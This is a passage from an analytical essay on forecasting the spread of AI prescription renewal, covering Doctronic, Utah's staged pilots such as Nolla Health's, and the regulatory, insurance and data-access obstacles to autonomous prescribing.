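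The first reason is that the computer systems are already in place. A company that sells electronic health records can add a prescription renewal feature to software its customers use every day, as it can with note-drafting tools. This argument is strong for AI that prepares a renewal for a doctor to approve, because that needs no new permission. It is weaker for AI that renews prescriptions on its own, which most states don't allow and which needs data from several systems.

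Low cost could speed the uptake of medical AI, since cheap software removes one of the obstacles that held back electronic records. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that light regulation leaves Doctronic free to innovate in ways that lower costs and improve access for patients. The cost of insuring against mistakes remains, and it grows with the number of prescription renewals.

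Patients can also use the chatbot directly, which avoids the old problem of doctors paying for systems that save insurers money. Pavelle calls repeat use "off the charts", though the company's reported results give no figure for it. Rapid growth in health questions to chatbots is a poor guide to growth in AI prescribing, because patients need no permission to ask a chatbot for advice, but pharmacies can't fill a prescription that the law doesn't recognise.

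The remaining argument is that AI is improving quickly. Better models will make fewer mistakes with the information they have, but reasoning cannot supply the result of a kidney test that the software has never seen. A more capable system might fetch the patient's records, notice that a test is missing and arrange one. If so, progress in AI would remove part of what looks like an organisational obstacle, and Kapoor and his co-authors would be too pessimistic about this task.

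Utah offers some of the best evidence for fast change. About eight months after Doctronic's launch, the state authorised Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. By comparison, the DEA took eighteen years to write permanent rules for prescribing controlled drugs by telehealth. But the first stage of Nolla's pilot covers 100 patients, and physicians approve every prescription. Governments can evidently permit small experiments much faster than they used to, but this is weak evidence of how quickly they will allow routine use.

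AI-assisted renewals will probably spread quickly, but autonomous ones probably won't spread until laws permit them, insurance covers them and records are connected, so the two need separate forecasts. If a doctor approves each AI recommendation with one click, a measure that counts only autonomous renewals stays at zero, even though the software handles most of each renewal.

### Forecasts not yet due

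Public statements about the future of Utah's health AI pilots are hard to score. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports, without a date or number, that three new pilots could ultimately provide care plans and medications without human review. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs to Doctronic's list once the system proves safe, but also gives no date.

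Nolla's schedule is a plan, but it comes closer to a forecast that can be scored. Physicians are to review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. The software is then to prescribe for 500 patients with daily checks afterwards, and in the third stage with weekly checks of a sample. Utah's conditions for advancing include at least 95% agreement between software and physicians and no missed safety stops. Anyone who expects autonomous prescribing to arrive soon could put a probability on Nolla reaching the third stage by 5 October 2027, when the pilot ends.

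An expert panel or forecasting platform could ask about renewals in the same form. Forecasters would estimate the share of renewals without prior review in 2032, first assuming that the FDA has required clearance for such software by the end of 2028 and then assuming that it has not. The organisers would score the estimate whose condition was met and cancel the other. They would also ask for the probability that the FDA requires clearance by that date, which they could score in either case.

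The same steps apply in law and finance, though the answers differ. Utah's scheme is open to any regulated field, but the state says clinical uses dominate partly because care is so heavily regulated. A forecast of AI legal advice would start with state rules on who may practise law, and with whether a lawyer must sign the work. For a bank automating a compliance check, payment should be less of an obstacle than in medicine. The forecast would depend more on whether the bank's supervisor accepts a decision that no employee reviewed, and on who pays when the decision is wrong.
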